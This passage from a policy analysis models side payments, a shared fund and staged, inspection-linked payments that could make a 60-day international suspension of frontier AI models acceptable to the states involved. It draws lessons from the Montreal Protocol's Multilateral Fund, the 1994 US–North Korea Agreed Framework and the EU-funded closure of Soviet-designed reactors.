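where *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both countries behave alike and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), σ is 0.1 and *P* is 0.73, the laggard pauses only if *C* is at least 2.8. The leader's threshold is only about 0.4. If both countries put *C* at 2, the laggard races and the leader has to race too.

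The model doesn't include payments, but they are easy to add. If the countries commit in advance to giving the loser 30 per cent of the prize, the laggard's threshold falls to about 0.8, and a mutual pause becomes stable at *C* = 2. The promise works like insurance against losing. However, it depends on the winner keeping its word, and it would be hard to enforce against a country that had just built a superintelligence.

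Payments add nothing in what Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world, where each country would pause if it were sure the other would, and races only out of fear that the other won't. With equal countries and the same values of *W* and σ, this is the case for every *C* from about 1.6 to 8.9. Inspections would do more good than payments in that range.

### Access to AI as an inducement

Few proposals for AI treaties offer cash. More offer access to AI, an idea known as benefit sharing. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty organisation that would distribute the benefits of its research among member states, including those that an AI race would sideline. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would use pooled money to buy or develop AI systems and supply them to people commercial developers neglect.

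*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed agreements and finds that joint research, benefit sharing and trade recur as inducements. Scholefield, Martin and Barten consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising. They report an argument by Dennis and colleagues that benefit sharing could appeal to leading states too, because it might increase their share of the world market. They describe a plan in which states that meet international safety standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that don't.

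Access has an advantage over cash because it can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. Suppose A reserves capacity on its older models for C's hospitals and small firms during the suspension. This costs A's providers $0.1 billion and reduces the losses of C's users by $0.4 billion, so the surplus grows by $0.3 billion. If A offers this capacity only to states that sign and contribute, C would pay up to $0.4 billion for it, whereas C has no reason to pay for safety that it can get for free.

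Withholding access can also be a penalty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would normally let members trade AI chips with one another under supervision but not sell them to non-members. Members could make voluntary contributions to help others use safe AI, but no article provides cash for states that lose from the agreement. The related proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would offer states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions where these are not enough.

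In the invented case, a penalty that costs C more than $0.5 billion would make contributing the better choice. But much of that cost would fall on the hospitals and firms that are already losing the service and had no say in their government's decision. C might also turn to D for its AI, which would make the suspension less effective and give D more customers.

A state gives up much more when it shares access with a rival. One of Aarne and Petrie's ideas for preserving the balance of power is for the leader to share its best models with other states. The models could run on the recipients' own chips, set up so that the leader could not later withdraw them and the recipients could not copy them. Other states would then not have to rely on the leader's promise to share, but the leader would give away much of the advantage that made it reluctant to agree. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer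 a narrower promise that their AI will not threaten other states' security.

### Whether money can replace a lead

Money can compensate a state fairly well for losing an economic lead. If the state values its lead because it expects more sales next year, a payment equal to the lost profit leaves it about as well off. The lost profit is hard to estimate, but the states could use the same kind of evidence as for a provider's compensation claim.

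A military lead is different because its value depends on a rival's weakness. Suppose that the suspension lets B, not D, close the gap with A, and that this is worth $4 billion to B as well. The total benefit rises to $16 billion against a cost of $13 billion, so the surplus is $3 billion again. A needs at least $5 billion and B can now afford $7 billion, so on paper B could pay A to give up its lead.

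A would have good reason to refuse, because once B has caught up, A has less power to make it keep paying. Payment in instalments would only limit A's loss. B would also have reason to worry, since A could spend $5 billion on new data centres and try to regain its lead. A ban on using the money for AI wouldn't help much, because A could spend it on roads and move its own road budget to data centres.

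Protecting a state's lead usually costs less than compensating the state for losing it. Suppose D would lose $1.5 billion by joining the suspension and values the reduced risk at $0.5 billion, so it would join for $1 billion. If A then keeps its lead, its shortfall returns to $1 billion. The four states' benefits total $12.5 billion and their losses $10.5 billion, leaving a surplus of $2 billion. B could cover both shortfalls and still gain $1 billion. Without D, even $4 billion was too little to satisfy A. The danger, which Hoel and Schneider identified, is that paying D gives the next state a reason to wait for its own payment.

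The surplus can also return if governments come to see the danger as greater. Even with its lead at stake, A would accept the $4 billion that B and C can afford if it valued the reduced risk at more than $6 billion instead of $5 billion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on governments changing their view in this way. It lists the loss of the American lead among the agreement's costs, and argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments to act. A government that believed this would hardly need a side payment. One that thought the danger much smaller might accept payment for 60 days of its providers' lost sales, but it would be unlikely to give up its military advantage for a sum its rivals could afford.

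## Running a shared international fund

Since 1991, the Multilateral Fund has paid the governments of developing countries to give up chemicals their economies relied on. It is part of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known of these are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators and make plastic foam. Rich countries pay into the Fund, and developing countries receive the incremental cost of switching to something else.

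### How the London meeting won over China and India

The 1987 Montreal Protocol let developing countries wait ten years before cutting back on CFCs, but it offered them no money, and China and India stayed out. Talbot, in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, explains why. China had invested in 12 CFC factories at a time when fewer than one Chinese family in ten had a refrigerator. India's use of CFCs was growing by 30 per cent a year. One common CFC cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, and forecasters expected a substitute refrigerant to cost $3 a pound in 1994. Many developing countries also thought that the industrial nations had raised the alarm and should bear the whole cost.

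China and India did not need to join the treaty quickly. Talbot cites an estimate that world CFC consumption would have tripled if the developing countries outside the treaty had used CFCs at the same rate as rich countries.

In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and created the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets its budget at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. Talbot reports that the extra money depended on China and India joining. Donors made their pledges conditional in the same way. The United States promised $40 million, or $60 million if both countries joined, and Britain promised $9 million, or $15 million if they did.

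China and India also wanted the technology for making substitutes. Rich countries refused to give up their companies' patents, but they gave developing countries that did not receive effective technology a right to appeal. Some Western companies proposed joint ventures in India. By the end of the meeting, the Chinese and Indian delegations said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China announced in June 1991 that it would join, and the members raised the Fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), Britain's parliamentary record. India joined in 1992.

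India had complained that its likely share was $40 million, when phasing out CFCs might cost it $600 million. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper, supports the complaint, arguing that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over side payments and did not exploit it. But the London terms still rewarded holding out. Nobody increased the Fund for Brazil and Mexico, which had joined early and already begun to phase out CFCs.

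### Who pays and who is eligible

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, members that are not eligible for help pay according to the scale that the United Nations uses to divide its own budget, which depends mainly on national income. For the first three years, the members capped each member's share at 25 per cent. Without the cap, the United States would have paid about 28 per cent of the total. The cap reduced its bill to $13.3 million a year and raised Japan's share from about 12.8 to 13.4 per cent.

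Some delegations in London had wanted to divide the cost by each country's use of the chemicals in 1986, so that the biggest polluters paid most. The UN scale, which governments already used for their UN dues, is instead based on ability to pay.

A developing country qualifies for help if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Singapore did not qualify, so it owed $69,041 a year. Contributions must come on top of other aid. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* allowed a donor to meet up to 20 per cent of its contribution by helping a developing country directly.

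### Which costs count

Under Article 10 the Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs". The members settled what that covers in the Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*. It includes new equipment, patents, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions and, for a limited period, higher running costs. It also includes the cost of "premature retirement or enforced idleness" for factories that are not converted or replaced, the item closest to an AI suspension. The Fund subtracts savings, checks that no cost is claimed twice and pays only for the most cost-effective option.

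Suppose a refrigerator maker spends $900,000 on equipment and $100,000 on retraining. The new coolant costs it $200,000 a year more, but the new machines save $50,000 a year in electricity. If the Fund covers the net increase in running costs for two years, it pays $1.3 million in total. From the third year, the company bears the extra $150,000 a year itself or passes it on to customers.

Countries have argued about almost every part of running the Montreal Protocol's fund. India put the net cost of its national programme at about $1.6 billion. It had won approval for some $24 million over four years, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, which also blamed slow central decisions for financial losses. The Fund refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995, since owners by then knew that the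 chemicals were being phased out. It also reduced its payments by the share of a factory that belonged to owners in rich countries.

Members can disagree again about a cost that is already on the list. The 1992 list included the cost of importing substitutes. When the members later negotiated over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, a text published by the Ozone Secretariat had the same cost in square brackets, the usual sign that negotiators had not agreed.

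### From application to payment

A group of states that wanted to copy the Fund's procedure would need the following steps:

1. Every three years a panel of experts estimates what the eligible countries will need, and the member states agree on a budget.
2. Each eligible country sets up a national ozone office, surveys who uses the chemicals and writes a programme for replacing them.
3. The government and an international agency prepare a project and cost it against the list. The agencies are the World Bank, two UN programmes (for development and for the environment) and the UN's industrial development organisation.
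4. The Fund's own staff check the costs and send back weak proposals.
5. An Executive Committee approves or rejects the project.
6. The agency spends the money and reports the results. Under a multi-year agreement, the country receives the next instalment after a check confirms that it stayed within its limit for the chemical.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* give seven of the Committee's 14 seats to donors and seven to countries eligible for funding. The chair alternates between the two groups each year. The Committee tries to reach consensus, but if it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. When all 14 members vote, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a decision, such as spending that donors oppose or conditions that recipients oppose.

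*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) reports that the fund's committee showed early on that it would not approve everything to keep the peace. At its third meeting, it rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. The agencies were shocked, and coordinated better afterwards.

The Fund first funded one factory at a time, which left the same gap as a fishing buyback. While one foam maker gave up CFCs, another could open or expand. The Committee therefore moved towards agreements that covered a whole industry and limited its total use of the chemicals. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* found this far more effective than paying project by project, because it closed major loopholes.

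The agreements that closed the CFC factories were of this kind. In 1999 the Committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end production by 2010. China could at first make about 45,000 tonnes a year and India about 22,600, and both limits fell in steps to zero. The payments come to about $3,300 and $3,600 for each tonne of the initial yearly limits. At the 1987 price of $0.50 a pound, China's payment equalled about three years of sales. That seems generous for factories that could keep selling shrinking amounts for another decade, though the money also had to cover dismantling plants and helping workers. Apart from small amounts for medical inhalers, China stopped production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of schedule.

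### How much the Fund costs

The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion. Donors have paid less than that because unspent money from one period can count towards the budget for the next. The latest budget, for 2024 to 2026, was the largest at $965 million.

In November 2026 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, to settle the budget for 2027 to 2029. The expert panel had estimated a need of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million, the Ozone Secretariat reported. That is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate, and only $360 million of it is new money. The other $335 million is left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat called the support adequate, but many delegates said that it did not reflect what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695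 millones de dólares* (2026). Such a large leftover sum suggests that countries could not use the money as fast as donors supplied it, which makes the lower figure easier to defend.

### What the money achieved

The members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Fund was only part of the reason, since the treaty also restricted trade and substitutes became available.

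DeSombre's account shows how much the substitutes mattered. The United States had restricted some uses of CFCs before the treaty, so its companies had a reason to look for replacements. DuPont, the largest American producer, then called for international rules, because rivals abroad would face the same limits and need to buy new chemicals. The companies that made CFCs were also the main inventors of their replacements. The switch cost far less than many people had predicted, which also kept the Fund's costs down.

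The treaty also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out. By June 1990 about 60 states had joined without any promise of a fund, among them Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia and Mexico. For a small country that imported its CFCs, the trade ban and the ten-year delay could be reason enough to join. China and India faced the same trade rules, but they made their own CFCs and had large home markets, so the ban threatened them less. They joined only after the members offered money.

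This comparison is the best evidence that the Fund made a difference. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* likewise calls access to the Fund a major impetus for China's decision. But the London meeting also changed the terms on technology, and the scientific evidence had become much stronger since 1987, so the money may not have been the only cause, even for these two countries.

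Statistical work has concentrated on trade. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalised trade ratified the treaty's amendments faster. These countries may be more willing to sign treaties in general, and the result does not measure the Fund's effect. That effect would be hard to measure because nearly every developing country was eligible, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

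### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The worst known breach of the treaty came after the Fund had paid to close China's CFC factories. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that the concentration in the air of CFC-11, a CFC used mainly in foam, was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

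The global figures could not show which country was responsible. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also in *Nature*, combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with wind records to work out where the polluted air had come from. They found that eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could trace the rest, because many regions have no station close enough to detect their emissions.

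The Environmental Investigation Agency questioned Chinese foam makers, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. China inspected factories, seized illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to near their 2008–2012 level.

The Fund had little power to punish anyone. It had finished paying for the CFC closures years earlier, so it had no CFC payments left to withhold. It was still paying China to replace other chemicals, which gave it some influence. Atmospheric scientists did more to end the breach than the Fund's reporting system. They measured the air in Korea and Japan, so they did not need China's permission.

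That gap in the monitoring network remains. At the Kigali meeting, members discussed new measuring stations in poorly covered regions but couldn't agree on terms for the host countries or on measures against illegal trade. The Fund's committee had decided in July to pay for pilot monitoring projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

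### What an AI fund could copy

In the invented case, B pays A $1.5 billion and C pays A $0.5 billion to make a 60-day suspension acceptable. If the states paid through a shared fund instead, its list of eligible costs could follow the ozone list closely.

| Cost on the ozone list | Counterpart in an AI suspension |
|---|---|
| Enforced idleness of a factory | Computing contracts that a provider can't cancel for the 60 days |
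| Converting equipment | Moving customers' software to an older model |
| Retraining staff | Teaching hospital clerks to work without the strong model |
| Higher running costs for a limited time | Temporary staff until the service returns |
| Importing substitutes | Access to older models that C buys from A or B |
| Savings, which the Fund subtracts | Electricity saved, and revenue that moves to older models |

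The list should exclude the cost of chips that a provider bought after the eligibility date, just as the Fund refused claims for factories built after July 1995. It should also exclude the value of a state's lead over its rivals, because no accountant can verify it.

An AI fund should pay part of the agreed incremental costs rather than copy the promise to pay all of them. A loses $6 billion, and B and C together can afford at most $4 billion. Full payment makes sense for a poor country that did little to cause a problem and has more urgent uses for its money. A gains $5 billion from the added safety, so it can bear most of its own loss. The fund could use the list to check A's $6 billion loss and then pay a third of it, which is the $2 billion in the bargain.

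The balanced committee is worth copying if enough states take part. It reassures donors that recipients can't vote themselves money, and it stops donors from adding conditions after a recipient has committed itself. It would work badly with only three members. A would be the only recipient, and B and C the only donors, so a majority in each group would require all three to agree, and any of them could block a payment in the middle of a suspension. A small fund would do better to let an independent assessor apply rules the three states had already approved, and to hold votes only on changes to those rules.

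The committee also meets only two or three times a year, which suits factory conversions but not a 60-day suspension. The states would have to approve the list, the formula and the budget before any alarm, and keep the money ready.

Paying in instalments tied to measured results would also carry over, as would the lesson from China about scope. The agreement should cover every provider in A at once, or customers will move from the suspended models to another provider's equally strong one.

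A pledge like the one made in London is useful when the other states need a particular state to join. In the earlier example, A refuses unless D also joins, and each of them then needs $1 billion to break even. B and C could set up a $2.2 billion fund that pays A and D $1.1 billion each, but only if both sign. If B provides $1.65 billion and C $0.55 billion, B still gains $1.35 billion and C $0.45 billion. Like the ozone donors, B and C would probably want a clause saying that the payment sets no precedent for the next agreement. Article 10 contains a similar clause, and Talbot reports that the United States had worried about setting a precedent.

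### What an AI fund would have to do differently

Ozone-depleting chemicals had replacements, which made the rest of the treaty much easier. The nearest replacement for an AI service is an older model, and in the invented case only 40 per cent of the providers' revenue moves to it. Between suspensions, the fund could pay hospitals and firms to prepare and test their fallbacks, much as the ozone Fund paid for conversions. If this raised the share that moves to 60 per cent, the loss to A's providers would fall from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion, and users would lose less too.

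Providers also lack DuPont's reason to support a ban, since a blanket suspension gives them nothing new to sell. The agreement could give them a similar reason by letting any model return once it passes an agreed safety test. A provider that had invested in safety would then gain customers while its rivals were still suspended, so it might support the rule.

Replacements can create problems of their own, as HFCs did. The Fund is now helping countries give up HFCs as well, and has approved first plans for 91 of them, costing $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). An AI fund might likewise pay customers to switch to an older model, then have to pay them to stop using it if it turns out to be dangerous.

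In the ozone fund, rich countries paid poor ones. In an AI suspension, the state that needs paying may be the richest, because it hosts the providers. If contributions followed the UN scale, A would probably owe the most to a fund set up mainly to pay A. If they followed past responsibility, A would again owe most of the money. The states would therefore have to divide the bill by how much each one gains from the suspension, as in the cost-sharing rule described earlier.

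Voters in C would find this hard to accept, because they would be sending $0.5 billion to a richer country while their own hospitals went without a service. The fund could have a second account, closer to the Montreal model, in which A and B each pay $0.1 billion to cover the $0.2 billion that C's critical services lose. C's gain would rise from $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, while A would still gain $0.9 billion and B $1.4 billion. C would still do better if it stayed out, because it would gain $1 billion, but the advantage of staying out would shrink from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion.

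The CFC factories were meant to close for good. An owner who has dismantled a plant can't reopen it next month, so the ozone Fund could pay once and move on to other chemicals. A suspended AI model stays on the provider's computers, and everybody hopes it will come back. If the danger returns, the AI fund has to pay again. Three suspensions at $2 billion each would cost nearly as much as all the ozone Fund's budgets since 1991. An AI fund can't solve the problem with one-time payments, so its best investment is probably in making the next suspension cheaper, for example by paying for tested fallbacks.

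Violations would also be harder to detect under an AI fund than under the ozone treaty. CFC-11 drifts across borders, where foreign scientists can measure it. A model running in secret leaves no such trace, though a data centre's electricity use can give some indication of it. Inspectors would therefore need access to buildings, meters and records inside A and B. The members of the ozone treaty have struggled to agree even on air-sampling stations, which are far less intrusive, so the states should settle the terms of inspection before anyone pays into the fund.

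## Timing payments against verified suspension

In the bargain worked out earlier, B pays A $1.5 billion and C pays A $0.5 billion, leaving A $1 billion better off. This assumes that A keeps its models off for all 60 days and that B and C pay in full. Whether all three keep to the deal depends on when B and C pay.

If A receives the whole $2 billion on day one, it can restart its models the same day. It then loses no sales and gains no safety, but it keeps $2 billion, twice what it would gain by finishing the suspension. If A is paid only on day 60, the payers have a reason to default, because by then they have the safety they wanted. Defaulting saves B $1.5 billion and C $0.5 billion. It leaves A $1 billion worse off than if it had refused the deal, so a state that foresees a default will not sign.

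### Paying by the day

Sixty daily payments of about $33 million make both temptations much smaller. The table assumes that each day of suspension provides a sixtieth of the total safety benefit.

| Millions of dollars a day | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit | 83.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| Loss from the suspension | −100.0 | −33.3 | −16.7 |
| Payment | +33.3 | −25.0 | −8.3 |
| **Gain** | **16.7** | **25.0** | **8.3** |

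All three states come out ahead every day, so none of them gains by ending the agreement early. But C could stop paying and hope that A continues the suspension, because A would still gain about $8 million a day from B's payments alone. Daily payments limit how much a state can take by cheating, but they don't prevent this free riding.

The last payment also creates an incentive to cheat. If the money arrives each morning, A can take $33 million on day 60 and restart, whereas finishing the suspension would gain it only $17 million. Cheating is worth half the final payment more to A than finishing, which is $167 million with ten-day instalments and $500 million with 30-day ones. If the money arrives each evening, B and C can skip the last payment. In theory the whole agreement then unravels, because a state that expects the other to cheat on day 60 has nothing to lose by cheating on day 59,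 and so on back to the start.

B and C can prevent this by depositing the whole $2 billion with a neutral bank before the suspension begins. The bank would release $33 million each evening, once inspectors confirm that A's models were off that day. A would then gain by complying each day, including the last, and neither B nor C could default.

### When the safety comes only at the end

Suppose instead that engineers need the 60 days to repair a flaw in the strongest models, and that an unfinished repair is worthless. With daily payments of $33 million, A is about $67 million a day worse off until the repair is done. If the agreement collapses on day 30, A has lost $2 billion, B $1.75 billion and C $0.75 billion, and none of them is safer.

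Even daily payments would expose A to default in this case. By day 10, A has lost $1 billion and has $5 billion of losses still to come, which equals what the repair is worth to it. From then on, A would rather finish without payment than stop. B and C can work this out too, so they can stop paying on day 11, after paying only $0.33 billion. A would finish the repair and end up $0.67 billion worse off than if it had never joined.

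Faster payments at the start protect A. If B and C cover its full loss of $100 million a day for the first 20 days, they still pay $2 billion in total. If the payments stop on day 10, A will have received $1 billion, enough to cover its losses to that point. But paying faster increases the risk to B and C. If A privately values the repair at only $3 billion, its best choice is to end the suspension on day 20, when the payments have covered its losses so far and finishing the repair would mean losing another $4 billion. B and C would then have spent $2 billion on an unfinished repair.

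### The Agreed Framework

In the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, both sides had to wait years for what they wanted most. North Korea had run a small reactor at Yongbyon since 1986. Christopher Lawrence writes in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) that the reactor could make enough plutonium for up to one bomb a year, and that two larger reactors under construction would have raised this to about 30. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, suspected that North Korea had already made plutonium in secret. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that stopped inspectors from checking this, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Pollack (2003) recounts in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* that the Clinton administration reportedly planned an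 air attack. A visit by former President Carter led to talks instead.

The United States and North Korea signed the *Agreed Framework* (World and Japan Database, 1994) on 21 October. North Korea had one month to freeze its reactors and the plant that extracted plutonium. The United States had three months to start sending heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy North Korea gave up. It also promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. North Korea had to allow full inspection of its past nuclear activities after a "significant portion" of the new reactor project was finished but before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete.

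The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the oil and the reactors. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Jones 1999), US General Accounting Office testimony to Congress, reports that North Korea had received 1.9 million tons of oil, costing $222 million, by July 1999. Shipments were irregular for the first three years because KEDO could not always pay for them. The Arms Control Association reported that deliveries due by 21 October 1997 finished in early December, partly because North Korea had poor unloading facilities. American payments to KEDO eventually totaled about $404 million, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin 2014).

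The reactors fell much further behind. Main construction began in February 2000, and builders poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing. By then KEDO expected to deliver the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005.

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and monitored the freeze, but they made no progress in verifying North Korea's past nuclear activity, which the agency said would take three to four years. The GAO had warned that delays to the reactors could delay these checks, because the agreement tied them to stages of construction. The IAEA reported that North Korea declined to start the checks in November 2001, giving the reactor delays as its main reason. But KEDO couldn't deliver the nuclear parts until the checks were complete, so Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* predicted that the refusal would delay the reactors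 further. Each side was waiting for the other, and the agreement had no smaller step that either could take first.

The agreement collapsed within three months. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. On 14 November KEDO decided to stop the oil from December. It also cut reactor work to a minimum to pressure North Korea, and called this policy an "invisible slowdown" (Brookings, 2006). On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how, between 21 and 24 December, North Koreans cut seals and disabled cameras at the reactor, the fuel plant and the plutonium plant, and cut the seals on a pool holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods. The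 last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and restarted the reactor. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project on 31 May 2006, according to KEDO's history. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

### Why the agreement failed

President Bush said in 2003 that the United States had kept its side and North Korea had not. The enrichment programme supports his charge against North Korea, which had promised to carry out a 1992 declaration that ruled out enrichment. An article on History News Network argues that Washington got what it most wanted at the start and then did not deliver, and the delays to the oil and reactors support that. *Did North Korea Cheat* asks whether American officials exaggerated the uranium evidence and blurred the difference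 between weapons-grade enrichment and lower levels.

Both governments may have broken promises. Pollack argues that each was already dissatisfied and that the uranium findings let both treat their obligations as void. Lawrence blames a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Once North Korea had dismantled its plutonium plant, it would have had no leverage left to hold the United States to its promises.

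In Lawrence's view, building the reactors was supposed to solve this because the United States would invest so much money in North Korea that it would want the project to succeed. But Congress was unwilling to pay for them, so South Korea and Japan agreed to bear most of the cost. The allies had invested nearly $2 billion by the time the agreement collapsed, while the United States could leave without losing much money.

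Lawrence also found that North Korea's nuclear activity varied with the progress of the reactor project. This looks more like hedging against default than a plan to cheat all along, though a correlation over eight years can't establish the government's motives. The freeze still achieved a lot. The two unfinished reactors fell into ruin, and Lawrence estimates that North Korea lost more than 98 per cent of its emerging capacity to make plutonium.

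In 2007 six governments, including both Koreas, China and the United States, tried tying aid to smaller steps. North Korea would receive 50,000 tons of oil for shutting its Yongbyon nuclear site, compared with the 2 million it had demanded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea pact marks major shift for Bush*. It could receive up to 950,000 tons more, or the equivalent in equipment, as it disabled the site. IAEA inspectors confirmed the shutdown in July.

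By March 2009 North Korea had received 745,110 tons of oil and equivalent aid, but disputes over how to verify the work had repeatedly slowed deliveries. North Korea stopped cooperating with inspectors in April and tested another nuclear bomb in May. Paying in small steps limited what the payers lost but did not settle the disagreement about inspection.

### Closing reactors in Eastern Europe

The European Union had more success with eight Soviet-designed reactors, because it could offer membership. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had to close them as a condition of joining, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *European report criticises progress in decommissioning Soviet era reactors*. Bulgaria shut two at Kozloduy in 2002 and two more in 2006, just before it joined on 1 January 2007. Slovakia and Lithuania joined in 2004, before most of their closures. Slovakia shut one reactor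 at Bohunice in 2006 and the second by 2009.

Lithuania closed one reactor at Ignalina at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009. In a 2008 referendum, most voters wanted to keep the second one running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Lithuania's EU accession treaty had already set the closing date, so missing it would have broken EU law.

All eight reactors closed, but the EU's costs kept rising. Its support for decommissioning from 1999 to 2020 was due to reach €2.95 billion, including €1.55 billion for Lithuania, according to World Nuclear News' *Funding gaps remain in decommissioning of East European reactors*. The EU also spent €890 million on energy projects to replace the lost electricity. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, gives the total for 1999 to 2013 as €2.85 billion. If that figure includes the energy projects, the EU added about €1 billion after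 the last reactor had closed.

Even so, Lithuania was €1.56 billion short in 2016, and the gap had grown since 2011. The European Court of Auditors found that the three countries contributed little themselves and that the EU's funds had not encouraged them to finish on time or at a reasonable cost, according to EUbusiness' *Kozloduy nuclear power plant*. The EU had tied its greatest reward to closing the reactors and had no comparable reward for taking them apart cheaply.

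Ukraine had no offer of EU membership. In December 1995 the G7 countries and the European Commission signed a memorandum with Ukraine that set out about $2.3 billion in support, mostly loans, for closing the Chernobyl power station by 2000. Ukraine's government complained repeatedly that the money was late and asked for more help to finish two replacement reactors at Khmelnitsky and Rivne.

One of Chernobyl's two working reactors closed in 1996 and the other on 15 December 2000, as agreed. About a week before the second closure, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had approved a $215 million loan for replacement reactors, but Ukraine later rejected the loan's conditions and finished the reactors without the loan. Ukraine had shut the plant before it received one of the main things it wanted, as A would if B and C paid on day 60.

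### What releases each payment

The three states can't offer anything as valuable as EU membership for a 60-day suspension, so they have to rely on frequent payments and good evidence. Any customer can check that a model is off for the public by trying to use it, but copies that a provider or government is running privately are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. They also recommend counting chips, installing cameras, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers.

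Another of their proposals would suit the 160,000 chips that run A's older models. Inspectors could limit the data flowing in and out of each small group of chips, so that the chips could still serve customers but couldn't exchange enough data to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that most verification methods needed years of further research, and that electricity use is a poor guide to what a busy chip is doing if a government wants to hide it. Electricity use can still show whether the chips that A reports as idle are idle.

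Thorough daily checks might cost too much. In Gan's model of a pause, doubling the cost of monitoring makes voluntary cooperation impossible from the start. Gan also finds that deterring a follower with as many chips as the leader takes about 2.7 times the baseline amount of monitoring.

A could receive $20 million each evening after a quick check of public access and electricity meters. The bank would hold back the other $13.3 million a day and release it as a $133 million lump sum after a full inspection every ten days. A would still gain about $3 million on an ordinary day, so it would have no reason to leave between inspections. Over 60 days it would receive the same $2 billion.

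The rules must also cover missing evidence. KEDO put flow meters in the seven North Korean plants that burned its oil. In 1999 the meters at Sonbong, the largest user, failed for more than three months. North Korea reported unusually high consumption during the failure, and consumption returned to normal after the repair. KEDO found no sign of tampering and blamed the poor power supply, but it could not check North Korea's figures. American officials thought perhaps 5 per cent of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses. If a meter in A's data centre fails, the bank should hold that day's money until an inspector has visited, so that A gains nothing from a broken meter.

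### Responding to a suspected breach

In 2002, KEDO stopped sending the oil that paid for a freeze inspectors could see, because of a suspected breach elsewhere. The oil and other KEDO costs came to $90.5 million for the United States that year. KEDO could have halted construction of the reactors, which already depended on wider compliance, and kept sending oil while diplomats argued about uranium.

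Continuing the oil shipments to North Korea would have rewarded a government that had apparently broken its word, and Congress might have refused to pay for them. But the CIA thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating, while the spent fuel at Yongbyon already contained plutonium. North Korea regained control of that fuel within weeks of losing the oil, and later extracted the plutonium.

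A's agreement should therefore pay separately for each obligation. If inspectors suspect that A is training a new model on freed chips, the bank would hold back the payment for idle chips and keep paying for the models that are off. A would have to admit inspectors within a day, and they would then have three days to report. If they found nothing, A would receive the money with interest. If they found a breach, or A refused entry, the bank would return the money to B and C.

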